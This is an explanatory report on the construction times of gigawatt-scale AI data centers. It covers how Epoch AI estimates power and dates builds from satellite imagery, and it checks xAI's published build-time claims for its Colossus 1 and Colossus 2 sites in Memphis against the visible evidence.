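# How fast gigawatt-scale AI data centers have been built, and how fast one could be replaced

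## What it means for a gigawatt data center to be built

A gigawatt AI data center is a campus of large buildings filled with specialized chips that train and run AI systems, and equipped to draw about 1,000 megawatts (MW) of electricity. A large nuclear reactor produces about that much, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) compares it to the demand of around a million American homes. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI computing, and much of what outsiders know about these sites comes from its public database. Epoch AI estimates that a site typically costs about $30 billion per gigawatt, roughly two thirds of it for the computers. The first campuses of this size entered service in 2026.

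Published build times for large data centers vary widely. Quartz (2026) gives a general range of 18 to 36 months. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), a prospectus for investors, reports that the company's AI subsidiary, xAI, brought a first cluster of chips online in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. These figures may both be right, because they cover sites of different sizes and have different start and end points. Estimating how fast an owner could replace a lost data center requires knowing what each figure counts.

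### The parts of a campus

The computers stand in long, flat-roofed halls, in racks a little over two metres tall. One common model, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, such a rack uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Designers accept this density because chips exchange data faster when they are close together. Cables and switches connect the racks so that a very large number of chips can work on a single training run.

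Almost all of the electricity turns into heat. Liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which is piped out of the hall. Outside, the heat is usually released into the air by air-cooled chillers or cooling towers. An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration machine with rows of fans on top that blow air over its coils. A cooling tower evaporates some of the water. Either way, much of the equipment has to stand outdoors, which is very useful to people who measure these sites from above.

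Power usually comes from the grid. Friedman's *Data Centers and the Grid*, an article in the trade journal POWER Magazine, says a 400 MW campus needs its own high-voltage substation fed by several transmission lines, large transformers to lower the voltage, switchgear to distribute the current, and batteries to keep the servers running through interruptions. The campus has to keep running if any one piece of equipment fails. Some operators also install gas turbines on site, or start with turbines and connect to the grid later. Rows of diesel generators provide backup.

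### What has to wait and what can overlap

Part of the work has a fixed order. Crews clear and level the land, pour foundations, raise the frame and close the roof before anyone brings in equipment that rain would ruin. During fit-out, they install power, cooling, racks and network equipment inside the finished shell. Engineers then test the power, cooling and computing equipment before normal use, a stage called commissioning. OpenSpace, which sells software for construction sites, says testing progresses from factory tests to integrated tests, in which power, cooling and controls run together under load. It warns that defects from earlier phases often surface only then.

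Much of the other work can also overlap if the builder plans for it. Factories can make walls and electrical assemblies while crews are still digging. At Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas that serves OpenAI, suppliers made more than 600 finished wall panels off site in about two months. Building Design+Construction's *What hyperscale data centers teach the construction industry* reports that crews then installed them in as little as seven days, a job that might normally have taken eight weeks. A campus with several buildings allows more overlap, since one crew can pour the foundations of the third building while another fits out the first. For this reason, Epoch AI leans toward the low end of its estimates for very large sites. It also notes that a builder may want to learn from the early buildings before committing to the later ones, which would reduce the overlap.

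The slowest steps are often getting permits, a grid connection and large transformers. According to ICT Today (2026), a trade magazine, permits take one to two years and the queue for a grid connection takes two to five. Large power transformers take an average of 128 weeks (about two and a half years) to arrive, according to Wood Mackenzie data cited by Quartz. A company that wants a campus running on grid power within two years of clearing the land therefore has to order transformers well before clearing starts, unless it already has some in stock.

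The critical path is the chain of dependent tasks that sets a project's earliest possible finishing date. Speeding up other tasks doesn't bring that date forward: if the grid connection arrives in year four and the campus has no other power supply, putting up the walls in seven days doesn't help it open sooner. Builders in a hurry therefore try to remove whole tasks from the path. On-site generation, or producing power at or next to the data center, can remove the wait for the grid. A retrofit, which converts an existing building such as a factory, removes most of the work on the shell. A greenfield build, on land with no usable building or large power supply, starts with neither shortcut.

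### Megawatts and computing capacity

A developer can describe the same site with two power figures that differ by hundreds of megawatts. IT power is the electrical capacity available to servers and network equipment. Facility power is IT power plus cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI puts the ratio between them at around 1.3, so that

800 MW of IT power × 1.3 = 1,040 MW of facility power.

Quartz reports that Nvidia's AI systems use 120 to 140 kilowatts per rack. At that rate, 800 MW can power roughly 5,000 to 6,000 racks, with some allowance for other IT equipment.

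The factor of 1.3 is an average. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes 1.2 at peak load for hyperscalers, the companies such as Google and Amazon that run the largest fleets of data centers, and 1.4 for other owners, unless there is evidence for another value. A campus with 800 MW of IT power therefore has 960 MW of facility power at a factor of 1.2 and 1,120 MW at 1.4, so it counts as a gigawatt facility only at the higher factor. IT power is the better measure of size because a less efficient campus needs less of it to reach a gigawatt, about 714 MW at 1.4 compared with 833 MW at 1.2. Both IT power and facility power are capacities, and Epoch AI notes that average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

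Even IT power is an imperfect guide to how much computing a site can do, since newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch therefore also counts in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance. It multiplies the number of chips at a site by the peak number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second, then divides by the H100's figure, 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup>. In Epoch's listing from late 2026, for example, Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has a quarter more IT power than Stargate Abilene (1,037 MW versus 824 MW) but a fifth less computing capacity (818,000 H100e versus 1,019,000). An owner who lost a site and wanted the same training capacity back would need to match its H100e, and could do so on fewer megawatts with more efficient chips.

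### How Epoch AI dates a build

Nobody keeps an official record of when data centers open. American power plants appear in a monthly federal dataset; data centers, as SynMax's *How accurate is our data center forecasting* points out, have no equivalent. (SynMax sells forecasts that it makes from satellite images, so it has an interest in the gap.) Outsiders have to infer the dates, and Epoch infers three of them for each large site:

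- Construction start: the first visible land clearing or building work on the site.
- First operation: the date of the first sign that the site is drawing live electrical load or operating.
- Gigawatt threshold: the date on which the site's facility power first reaches 1,000 MW, whether or not the campus is finished.

The start of construction is the easiest milestone to see. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites arrive roughly every three days and are sharp enough to show bare earth and new roofs, though clouds can hide a site for longer. Epoch also uses local permits and sharper commercial images, which come irregularly.

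The date of first operation is harder to establish. Ideally it would be the day the first part of a site runs AI chips under load, but satellite images do not show the inside of a building, and a live electrical load does not prove that the chips are working. Epoch AI looks for official documents, or for a finished building with cooling and power equipment beside it. By default, it adds 150 days to the date the roof is complete, a typical allowance for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch postpones the date until there is evidence of both. Where no better evidence is available, the time from roof to operation is therefore an assumption and cannot be used to show how long fit-out takes. The default may also be too long for the fastest builders, since xAI completed an entire conversion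 in 122 days, less than Epoch allows for fit-out alone.

The gigawatt threshold depends on an estimate of power, and here the outdoor cooling equipment comes in. Analysts identify the type of chiller or tower, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove from a model that Epoch fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. Cooling systems remove heat from lights and power supplies as well as from servers, so Epoch divides the total by a "cooling overhead" to arrive at IT power:

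IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

It then multiplies by the peak ratio of 1.2 or 1.4 to get facility power. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, seven towers with two 5.5-metre fans each gave an estimated cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document.

Permit applications for backup generators provide a cross-check. Diesel generators pollute, so their owners normally need an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although this rule is becoming less reliable at the largest sites. Where the number and type of chips are public, Epoch can calculate IT power from them instead of using the cooling model, and it considers this method more trustworthy.

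The true cooling capacity could in principle be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how hard the operator runs the equipment, but Epoch has found much smaller errors. Where Epoch had another figure to compare with, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch tuned the model partly on those same reference values, so the comparison makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is. A further analysis suggests that 80% of Epoch's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Stargate Abilene, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

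Misidentifying the type of cooling equipment can cause larger errors in power estimates. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, Epoch at first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated the power at 1.5 gigawatts, which it recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling model does not cover standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside.

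An error in Epoch's estimate of a campus's capacity also shifts the estimated date on which it reaches one gigawatt. Suppose Epoch estimates that a campus has just reached 1,000 MW, and the campus is growing by 100 MW a month. If the estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, the true figure could be 714 MW, in which case the campus will reach a gigawatt about three months from now, or 1,400 MW, in which case it did so four months ago. Gaps in time between images and permits add to the error, since a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 gigawatts by the time new evidence shows that it has passed one. Differences of a month or two between sites therefore mean little.

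The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives a partly independent view of the technique, as its author had worked on Epoch's database. It repeats a 2024 objection from the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they consume. The author grants that satellites cannot see indoor hardware but defends using them to check construction progress and make broad estimates of capacity. Such checks have some value, because in both of the report's case studies, a site in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, company announcements did not match the activity visible from above.

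### Where eighteen to thirty-six months comes from

Quartz took its range from a figure caption in Friedman's article in POWER Magazine. The figure comes from hi-tequity, where Friedman is an associate and supports the selection of data center sites. The range covers siting, building and commissioning, so it includes time before any land is cleared. The caption contrasts it with the five to ten years that new transmission lines typically need. Friedman gives no sample of projects and no method for the range. He describes campuses that use 300 to 600 MW as starting to be discussed, and says developers are still exploring gigawatt sites.

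The familiar figure is a practitioner's rule of thumb for large data centers in general, though it could still be a good one. Harvard's Belfer Center gives a similar figure of 18 to 24 months for hyperscale construction, also to make a point about how slow the grid is.

In an analysis of why growth in AI computing might slow down, Epoch AI estimates a lead time of one to two years for a data center with hundreds of thousands of GPUs and one to three years for one that needs more than a gigawatt. The summary table gives two to three years, in a row that also covers large power plants. These lead times start with planning, though Epoch notes that the term is tricky to define precisely. The estimates are based on a few examples and on judgement. Epoch's database has a separate range, measured from the start of construction to a gigawatt of facility power. In November 2025 that range was 1 to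 3.6 years, and several of the finishing dates were still projections.

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Its prospectus compares xAI's 122 days, and 91 days for the first cluster at a second site, with an "industry benchmark" of approximately two years to bring a 100 MW greenfield data center online. SpaceX calls the comparison illustrative and doesn't cite a source for the benchmark, though a general list of forty-one sources near the front of the document may include it. The benchmark is for a site a tenth of the size of a gigawatt campus, built on empty land, whereas the 122 days began with a factory shell already standing. SpaceX was also trying to sell shares. Two years may still be a reasonable estimate for 100 MW, but it isn't evidence of how long a gigawatt campus takes to build.

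SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) comes closest to measuring build times. The company followed 138 American projects, totaling 9 gigawatts, that were due to open in 2025. It checked satellite images every week for land clearing, the first structure and the completion of construction. The median build was five months shorter than in its older data. SynMax also found that large sites were finishing at least as fast as small ones.

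That second finding seems to conflict with Epoch's view that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time, but the two may be compatible. SynMax's projects average about 65 MW, so they provide little evidence about gigawatt-scale ones. SynMax also measures from the start of land clearing, after much of the planning and permitting that Epoch includes. It publishes the improvement in the median but reserves the median itself for customers. Its data cover only projects that get under way. Developers had announced nearly 600 projects for 2026, and SynMax thought about 200 of those were likely to open.

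### When the clock starts and stops

The published build times cover different stretches of the work. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* defines another measure, "time to power", as the time from a developer's request for a grid connection to the day the utility can deliver power. It averages four years in the United States.

| Source | Time | Clock starts | Clock stops | Size of site |
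|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | 18–36 months | Siting | Commissioning | Hyperscale |
| Belfer Center | 18–24 months | Construction | Not specified | Hyperscale |
| Epoch AI, lead times | 1–3 years | Planning | Deployment | Over 1 GW |
| Epoch AI, database | 1–3.6 years | Construction start | Gigawatt threshold | 1 GW or more |
| SpaceX | About 2 years | Not specified | "Online" | 100 MW |
| Electrical Contractor | 4 years on average | Grid request | Utility can deliver power | Any |

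A single site can produce nearly as wide a spread of build times. Suppose a developer buys land in January of year one, gets a permit in July and clears the ground in September. The first rack arrives in October of year two, and the first cluster runs that December. The campus passes a gigawatt in December of year three, and the last building opens in June of year four. The build took 2 months from first rack to first cluster, 15 from land clearing to first cluster, 27 from land clearing to a gigawatt, and 41 from land purchase to full campus. The developer could truthfully announce any of these figures, and would probably choose the shortest.

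The word "operational" also has no fixed meaning. Epoch notes that some companies use it from the day a site begins to draw power, and others from the day a computing cluster comes online. Definitions of a site's boundary can vary too. Epoch generally treats buildings with a common owner or operator as one data center if they lie within about 10 kilometres of each other, and SpaceX uses the name Colossus II for data centers in two states. With a wider boundary, a data center reaches one gigawatt sooner because more buildings count toward the total.

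Most announcements also leave out how much power capacity was running at the end of the build time they report. If the first cluster in the imaginary campus drew 100 MW, its fifteen months should be compared with SpaceX's benchmark for a 100 MW site, since the other 900 MW took another year.

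## xAI's Colossus 1: a factory converted in about four months

Colossus 1, the Memphis cluster behind the 122-day figure, occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory in the southwest of the city. xAI built it to train its chatbot, Grok. The project needed votes from public bodies and met organised opposition from residents, so it produced more public records than most data centers do. Outsiders can use those records to date many of the steps and check xAI's account.

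### From empty factory to 230,000 chips

The factory had stood empty since 2020. In December 2023 a holding company called Phoenix LLC bought it for $35 million, according to *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a 2026 article in the newsletter Infrastructure Research. The article counts the purchase as the start of xAI's build. That is doubtful, because Lockwood, who keeps online notes on large computing clusters, describes the building as leased to xAI, so Phoenix may only have been the landlord. At a product launch, xAI's own team said it had decided in April 2024 to build a data center, according to *xAI’s Grok 3 Goes Live*, an article on the Tesla fan site TeslaMagz.

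The first sign of construction in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a dated record of the site, is a new road on 24 April 2024, though crews could have started earlier indoors. The Greater Memphis Chamber announced the project on 5 June. Hetzner (2024) wrote in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus* that xAI had selected the site only in June, but work was visible six weeks before the announcement.

The first racks arrived about a month later. In an interview covered in The Stack's *Has Elon Musk's xAI broken a supercomputer deployment record?*, Musk said xAI took 19 days from getting the hardware to starting training. He announced the start of training on 22 July, so the racks must have begun to arrive around 3 July.

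Epoch AI dates the site's growth as follows:

| Date | Days since construction start | IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 August 2024 | 109 | 35 MW | 25,000 H100e |
| 2 September 2024 | 131 | 139 MW | 100,000 H100e |
| 17 February 2025 | 299 | 278 MW | 200,000 H100e |
| 22 July 2025 | 454 | 340 MW | 276,000 H100e |

The first 200,000 chips were 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. The last 30,000 were from Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. They added 22% to the site's IT power and 38% to its computing capacity. In July 2024 Musk planned to add 300,000 Blackwell chips by the following summer. The factory got a tenth of that number, and xAI put its next large cluster at a second Memphis site, which an affiliate bought in March 2025.

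Other counts agree fairly well with the final figures. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) put the site at about 230,000 chips and 300 MW. Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to use all of Colossus 1, reported over 220,000 chips and more than 300 MW. Epoch AI's estimate fell to 268 MW in September 2025, when xAI was replacing air-cooled chillers with cooling towers, and returned to 340 MW in November. The dip may reflect Epoch AI's cooling model more than a change in the chips, since *xAI's Colossus 2* described the cluster as fully operational that September.

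### Which 122 days

On Monday 2 September 2024, Musk wrote that xAI had brought a cluster of 100,000 H100s online over the weekend. "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days," he added. He gave no start date, but counting back from that weekend puts it between 1 and 3 May. Epoch AI dates the first visible work to about a week earlier, which would make the build 131 days, close to Musk's figure.

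Some accounts instead end the 122 days in July, including the newsletter article *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, which says the cluster came online that month. The confusion probably comes from Musk's post of 22 July, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk fires up the most powerful AI training cluster* (2024), which announced the start of training and described a cluster of 100,000 chips. But a 122-day build ending on 22 July would have started on 22 March, and xAI says it didn't decide to build until April.

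It is also very unlikely that 100,000 chips were running in July. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI's Memphis Supercluster has gone live* (2024) cited an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that about 32,000 chips were on site, with the rest due by the fourth quarter. Its reporter doubted that training had started, since engineers need time to debug a new cluster. Three weeks later, Epoch AI's figure was still only 25,000 H100e, the size of one of the building's four halls. First operation was therefore on 22 July at the earliest, 89 days after construction started, or on 11 August by Epoch AI's record.

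It is harder to establish how much was running on 2 September. Epoch AI's figure of 139 MW has the same date as Musk's post and is probably based on it, so it may not be independent confirmation. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s xAI supercomputer gets 150MW power boost*, xAI didn't have enough power to run all 100,000 chips at once until it got more from the grid, and that increase was approved in November. Lockwood also mentions rumours that xAI had not designed the four halls to run as a single system. If the rumours are true, the largest training run the site could support would have been smaller than the chip count suggests.

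The best evidence on xAI's side is *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* (Kennedy, 2024). Kennedy toured the building and reported four halls running with around 100,000 chips. He couldn't open a server because they were all busy with training jobs. Supermicro, which makes the servers, sponsored the piece, and Musk and his team gave special approval for it. It is still good evidence that a very large cluster was working by the end of 2024, but it doesn't show whether all of it was working on day 122.

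Counting from early May also leaves out that xAI had by then picked a building, begun work on the site and gained access to chips. Hetzner reports that xAI took AI chips already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company, while Microsoft, Google and Amazon were competing for the same model. The 100,000-chip cluster took between four and five months from the decision to build, and eight or nine from Phoenix's purchase of the factory, which is still short for a site of this size.

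### Whether the doubling took 92 days

xAI launched Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. During the livestream it said that it had doubled the cluster from 100,000 to 200,000 chips in 92 days, a figure repeated in Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s xAI launches Grok-3* and much of the trade press. If the 92 days began on 2 September, when the first phase ended, they ran out on 3 December. But the first date on which Epoch AI credits the site with 200,000 chips is the day of the launch, 168 days after 2 September. Even then, xAI reported running jobs on "150K+" chips, which needn't mean all 200,000.

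The claim could still be true if the work started later. NVIDIA wrote in late October 2024 that xAI was doubling the cluster. If the 92 days had begun by then, they were over by the end of January, and xAI may have waited until its next product launch to mention them. Buntz (2025), in *Musk's xAI launches Grok 3*, gives eight months for all of Colossus. Counted from early May, that would put the end in early January. xAI has not published a start or end date for the 92 days, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

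For estimating how fast an owner can add capacity, 168 days is the safer figure. It is the longest the second phase can have taken if xAI's chip count is right, and it includes any idle time between the two phases. By that measure, the second 100,000 chips took longer than the first, although the building was ready and the crews had done the job once. Chip supply may be the reason. Musk had said in September that the doubling would include 50,000 H200s, and according to Hetzner's report, he still had to procure them. Tesla's stock of chips had helped with the first phase, but it couldn't supply the newer H200s.

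### How xAI saved time

xAI did not have to build foundations, a frame or a roof because it converted an existing factory. The building had 785,000 square feet (about 73,000 square metres) of floor that could bear the weight of server racks. The fit-out was still a large job, since the building was designed for making appliances and xAI had to bring in power cables, water pipes, chillers and a network.

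xAI moved some of that work into other companies' factories. Dell and Supermicro each supplied about half of the racks. Kennedy describes the Supermicro ones, which hold eight servers with eight chips each, along with a unit at the bottom that pumps coolant through all of them. A heat exchanger on the back door, much like a car radiator, cools the air that the server fans blow out. Each rack therefore gets rid of its own heat, and xAI didn't have to install massive air handlers in the halls. Crews could roll a rack into place and connect it to power, water and the network.

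If Dell's racks held 64 chips each, as Supermicro's did, the 100,000 chips filled about 1,560 racks, and crews installed an average of about 26 racks a day between 3 July and 2 September. Musk's figure of 19 days covers only the time from the first rack to the start of training, when most of the racks were not yet switched on. The Stack points out that Cerebras, a chip company, got a supercomputer running in three days in 2022. That machine had 16 servers, compared with about 12,500 for Colossus.

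Crews also did several stages at once. When Kennedy visited in August, one hall's worth of chips was already operating, according to Epoch AI, but he met people still laying network cable. On a visit during construction, he watched teams haul huge power cables into place, and he writes that he wouldn't have grasped how many people the project took if he had seen only the finished building. He credits the speed to a "surge of experts" from different suppliers working together. Nvidia says it built the site jointly with xAI. An owner without such help from its suppliers might not be able to match the pace.

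Commissioning seems to have overlapped with use as well. Buntz lists some of the faults the engineers had to track down, including mismatched firmware, bad cables and bit flips from cosmic rays. Another problem showed up only under load. When thousands of chips start and stop calculating together, their power draw jumps within milliseconds, and those swings strained the installation. To absorb the swings, the team put Tesla Megapacks, container-sized batteries, between the power supply and the servers.

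### The grid connection

The old factory's power supply helped xAI much less than the building did. In July 2024 the site had 8 MW from the grid. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.4 kilowatts of IT power per H100, so 8 MW could run fewer than 6,000 of the 100,000 chips, even if none of it went to cooling. Lockwood says the existing substation could handle up to 50 MW. He also notes that there is a 1.1-gigawatt gas power plant across the street, but xAI couldn't use its output without a bigger substation and permission to draw more from the grid.

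xAI asked for 150 MW, its expected peak demand. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), buys its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation. Any load above 100 MW needs TVA's approval, as West Kentucky Star's *TVA board meets in Murray; approves more power for Musk supercomputer* explains. On 29 July 2024 four local and environmental groups wrote to TVA's board to oppose the request. Their letter, Memphis coalition's *Memphis community opposition to TVA and MLGW request* (2024), raised the reliability of the grid, environmental review and a failure to obtain local approvals. Three days later MLGW (2024) wrote that its studies had found it could deliver 150 MW without harm to the grid, but that it would require upgrades first.

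TVA's board approved the 150 MW on 7 November 2024, according to *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (Saad, 2024). By Musk's account, the 100,000-chip cluster had already been online for more than two months. TVA's chief executive told the board that xAI had promised to install batteries and to show that it could cut its demand within 30 minutes of a request.

In January 2025 MLGW's chief executive told the city council that the utility was still working on the first 150 MW, which had already been approved. Fortune's *xAI could have power problems in Memphis* (2025) reports that this meant scheduling construction of a new substation, which xAI would pay for. By then xAI had asked for another 150 MW. Epoch AI's images show a second substation almost connected on 6 March 2025. A third looked complete that September, but its cables weren't visibly connected to the building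 until February 2026. *The Factory That Changed Everything* reports that TVA approved the second 150 MW on 12 February 2026, bringing the total to 300 MW.

According to the same newsletter article, xAI built two substations itself, each in 97 days and for $24 million, when MLGW would have needed 12 to 18 months. Building substations that quickly would remove one of the slowest items from the schedule, but the 97-day figure needs better evidence before anyone plans around it. The article dates the first substation to August 2024, five months before MLGW's chief executive described it as still to come. It may have confused the new substation with an upgrade of the old one, which TechRadar places in the summer of 2024.

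Paying for a substation can't explain the 122 days, though it may have got xAI its grid power sooner. On 2 September the grid could supply at most about 50 MW to a cluster with 139 MW of IT power, and temporary gas turbines on the site covered most of the rest. If xAI had waited for the second substation, the first 100,000 chips would have taken at least 307 days from early May.

### How far Colossus 1 was from a gigawatt

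The first cluster has 139 MW of IT power. Multiplying by 1.4, Epoch AI's factor for owners like xAI, gives 195 MW of facility power, about a fifth of the gigawatt threshold. The finished site has about 476 MW of facility power, less than half the threshold, and Epoch AI projects no further growth.

SpaceX's two-year benchmark for a greenfield site doesn't separate the time xAI saved by working quickly from the time it saved by using an existing building. An owner who lost a data center and had no empty factory available could expect only the time savings from working quickly.

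Growth also slowed as the site got bigger. xAI added an average of 1.1 MW of IT power a day up to 2 September 2024, 0.8 MW a day from then until February 2025, and 0.4 MW a day from February to July. At the fastest of those rates, an owner adding capacity in one continuous sequence would reach a gigawatt of facility power after about 22 months, within the usual range of 18 to 36 months. To do it in four months, the owner would have to fit out five clusters of this size at the same time. That would take two or three factories as large as this one, about a gigawatt of available power, and half a million H100s or a smaller number of newer chips.

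## xAI's Colossus 2: close to a gigawatt of servers in under sixteen months

For Colossus 2, xAI tried to repeat its earlier Memphis conversion at a much larger size, starting with a warehouse in the south of the city near the Mississippi border. Less than sixteen months after crews started to clear land, the site had nearly seven times as much IT power as the cluster xAI says it brought online in 122 days. SpaceX has published times of 91 and 64 days for parts of the build, counted from some point after land clearing began.

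### From land clearing to 946 MW

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues date the project from 7 March 2025, when xAI bought the warehouse and two adjacent plots of land. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the start of land clearing next to the warehouse a week earlier, to 28 February. The warehouse has about a million square feet of floor space (93,000 square metres), a quarter more than the factory that holds Colossus 1.

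| Date | Days since construction start | IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 October 2025 | 233 | 239 MW | 278,000 H100e |
| 6 April 2026 | 402 | 490 MW | 556,000 H100e |
| 15 June 2026 | 472 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e |
| By 30 November 2026 | 640 at most | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e |

Multiplying by 1.4, as for Colossus 1, gives 686 MW of facility power in April 2026 and 1,324 MW in June. On these figures, Colossus 2 passed one gigawatt between day 402 and day 472.

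Construction at Colossus 2 sped up over time, whereas growth at Colossus 1 slowed as the building filled up. Colossus 2 added 1.0 MW of IT power a day before October 2025, 1.5 MW a day from then until April 2026, and 6.5 MW a day from then until June. The last rate overstates the speed of construction, because some of the work on that capacity began months earlier. The average over all 472 days was 2.0 MW a day.

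The October date is fairly well supported. A satellite image from 8 September 2025 showed 121 chillers and a battery facility connected to the building, but crews had not finished connecting the gas turbines that were to power it. By 19 October the turbines looked connected. Epoch AI matched the site at this stage to the first cluster described in SpaceX's prospectus and to posts by Musk. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, dates first operation to January 2026 instead. The images show only the outside, so the later date is possible. It would mean the first cluster took more than 300 days.

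The June figure depends more on what the company has said. Epoch AI started from SpaceX's plan to add at least 220,000 chips and checked whether the site had the equipment to run them. It found enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generation for about 900 MW. Both are slightly below the 946 MW in the table, though even 850 MW would put the site over a gigawatt of facility power. On 1 June, SpaceX still said it expected to bring this phase online.

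On 25 September 2026, Musk posted that the site had 550,000 chips, compared with the 440,000 that the June figure corresponds to. If his count was right, all 550,000 were running by day 574 at the latest, about nineteen months after construction began. Heffernan's *SpaceX*, an article on a trading-news site, quotes the post. The article should be read with some caution because it also reports a Meta campus's planned capacity as already live.

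### What the 91 and 64 days count

SpaceX writes in its prospectus that it brought the first cluster at Colossus 2 online in 91 days, "even faster" than the 122 days at Colossus 1. That cluster has about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". A second cluster, with 110,000 newer GB300s and 220 MW, took 64 days. SpaceX gives no start or end date for either period. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the GPU servers alone, which is why its IT power figures are about 14% higher.

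The 91 days can't have started when xAI bought the warehouse, because they would then have ended on 6 June 2025, three months before the site's power supply was complete. Counting back from 19 October gives a start on 20 July, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues mention a post by Musk that showed some racks already installed in July. The 91 days therefore most likely started around the time the racks went in. By then, crews had been working on the site for about 142 days. If the cluster came online only in January 2026, as Skidmore says, the 91 days started even later, in October.

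Colossus 2's first cluster took 233 days from the start of construction, compared with 131 for the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1. It was also larger, and the two builds were almost equal in megawatts per day (1.0 and 1.1). Both were fast for their size, but the claim that xAI had become faster depends on leaving out the first 142 days of construction at Colossus 2.

SpaceX cites the 64 days as evidence that it can scale its facilities rapidly "once built", which suggests that they cover the installation of computers in a building that was ready for them. They probably didn't begin as soon as the first cluster was running. If they had, they would have ended on 22 December 2025, but the cooling equipment that Epoch AI associates with the second cluster still looked unfinished in an image from 13 January 2026. If the cluster came online between that image and the next one, on 6 April, the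 64 days began between 10 November and 1 February. The gap between the first two clusters in Epoch AI's record is 169 days.

Both of SpaceX's figures are plausible as installation times, given the number of racks. At 72 chips to a rack, 110,000 chips fill about 1,530 racks, almost the same number as in the first cluster at Colossus 1. Crews at Colossus 2 would have installed 17 racks a day for the first cluster and 24 a day for the second, compared with about 26 a day at Colossus 1. Crews don't seem to install racks any faster than they did in 2024, but each rack now does far more computing. A single 110,000-chip cluster has 278,000 H100e, slightly more than all of Colossus 1.

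The 64 and 91 days are useful estimates for an owner who has lost a data center but has another building with power and cooling ready. An owner with only a warehouse should expect the first cluster to take closer to 233 days.

### Warehouses, blocks and coolers

xAI added capacity in blocks of about 110,000 chips, or in larger steps made up of two such blocks. The June 2026 total of 440,000 chips is four blocks. Building this way let xAI use the first block for training while crews prepared space, power and cooling for the next. It also meant that a delay to one part of the site didn't hold up the rest.

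Cooling followed the same pattern. xAI installed air-cooled chillers first. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 of them by 22 August 2025, enough for roughly 200 MW. The chillers are separate factory-made units that crews can set down in rows, which may be why xAI used them for the block it needed soonest. For later blocks, xAI built long arrays of air-cooled condensers, which use large fans to release heat to the outside air without evaporating water. The first array was almost complete in January 2026 and working by April, so it took between three and six months. Epoch AI expects the site to also need mobile coolers to reach 1.5 gigawatts.

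The first warehouse was too small for a gigawatt in an ordinary single-storey layout. In September 2025 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that xAI could get around this by adding a second floor under the 40-foot roof, putting up a smaller building on one of its plots, buying land in Mississippi, or packing the equipment more tightly than usual. xAI later did at least two of these.

xAI bought a former GXO Logistics warehouse just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, in December 2025, according to the *xAI* entry in Baxtel's data center directory. Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, puts its floor area at about 810,000 square feet (75,000 square metres). SpaceX counts this building, called Macrohardrr, as part of Colossus 2. The site's power comes from gas turbines at a former power plant, also in Southaven. If the warehouse is the second building in Epoch AI's record,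 as seems likely, xAI had it running as a data center about six months after buying it. Crews began building its condenser array on 6 April, only ten weeks before the June figure.

The third building, Minihard, is newly built, and its roof was half complete on 15 June 2026. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that its construction took about five months and forecasts about four for the next site, Gun Range. Unlike the times for the two warehouses, both figures include building the shell, but they may not include installing the chips. The land, contractors and power plant were also already in place from the earlier buildings, and a company starting on an unfamiliar site would have to arrange these first.

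ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*, a Russian report based on one from Data Center Dynamics, gives the number of chips planned for each building:

| Building | Type | Planned chips |
|---|---|---|
| Macrohard | Converted warehouse | 330,000 |
| Macrohardrr | Converted warehouse | 220,000 |
| Minihard | New building | 220,000 |
| Gun Range and Spam | Two new buildings and a converted warehouse | About 420,000 |

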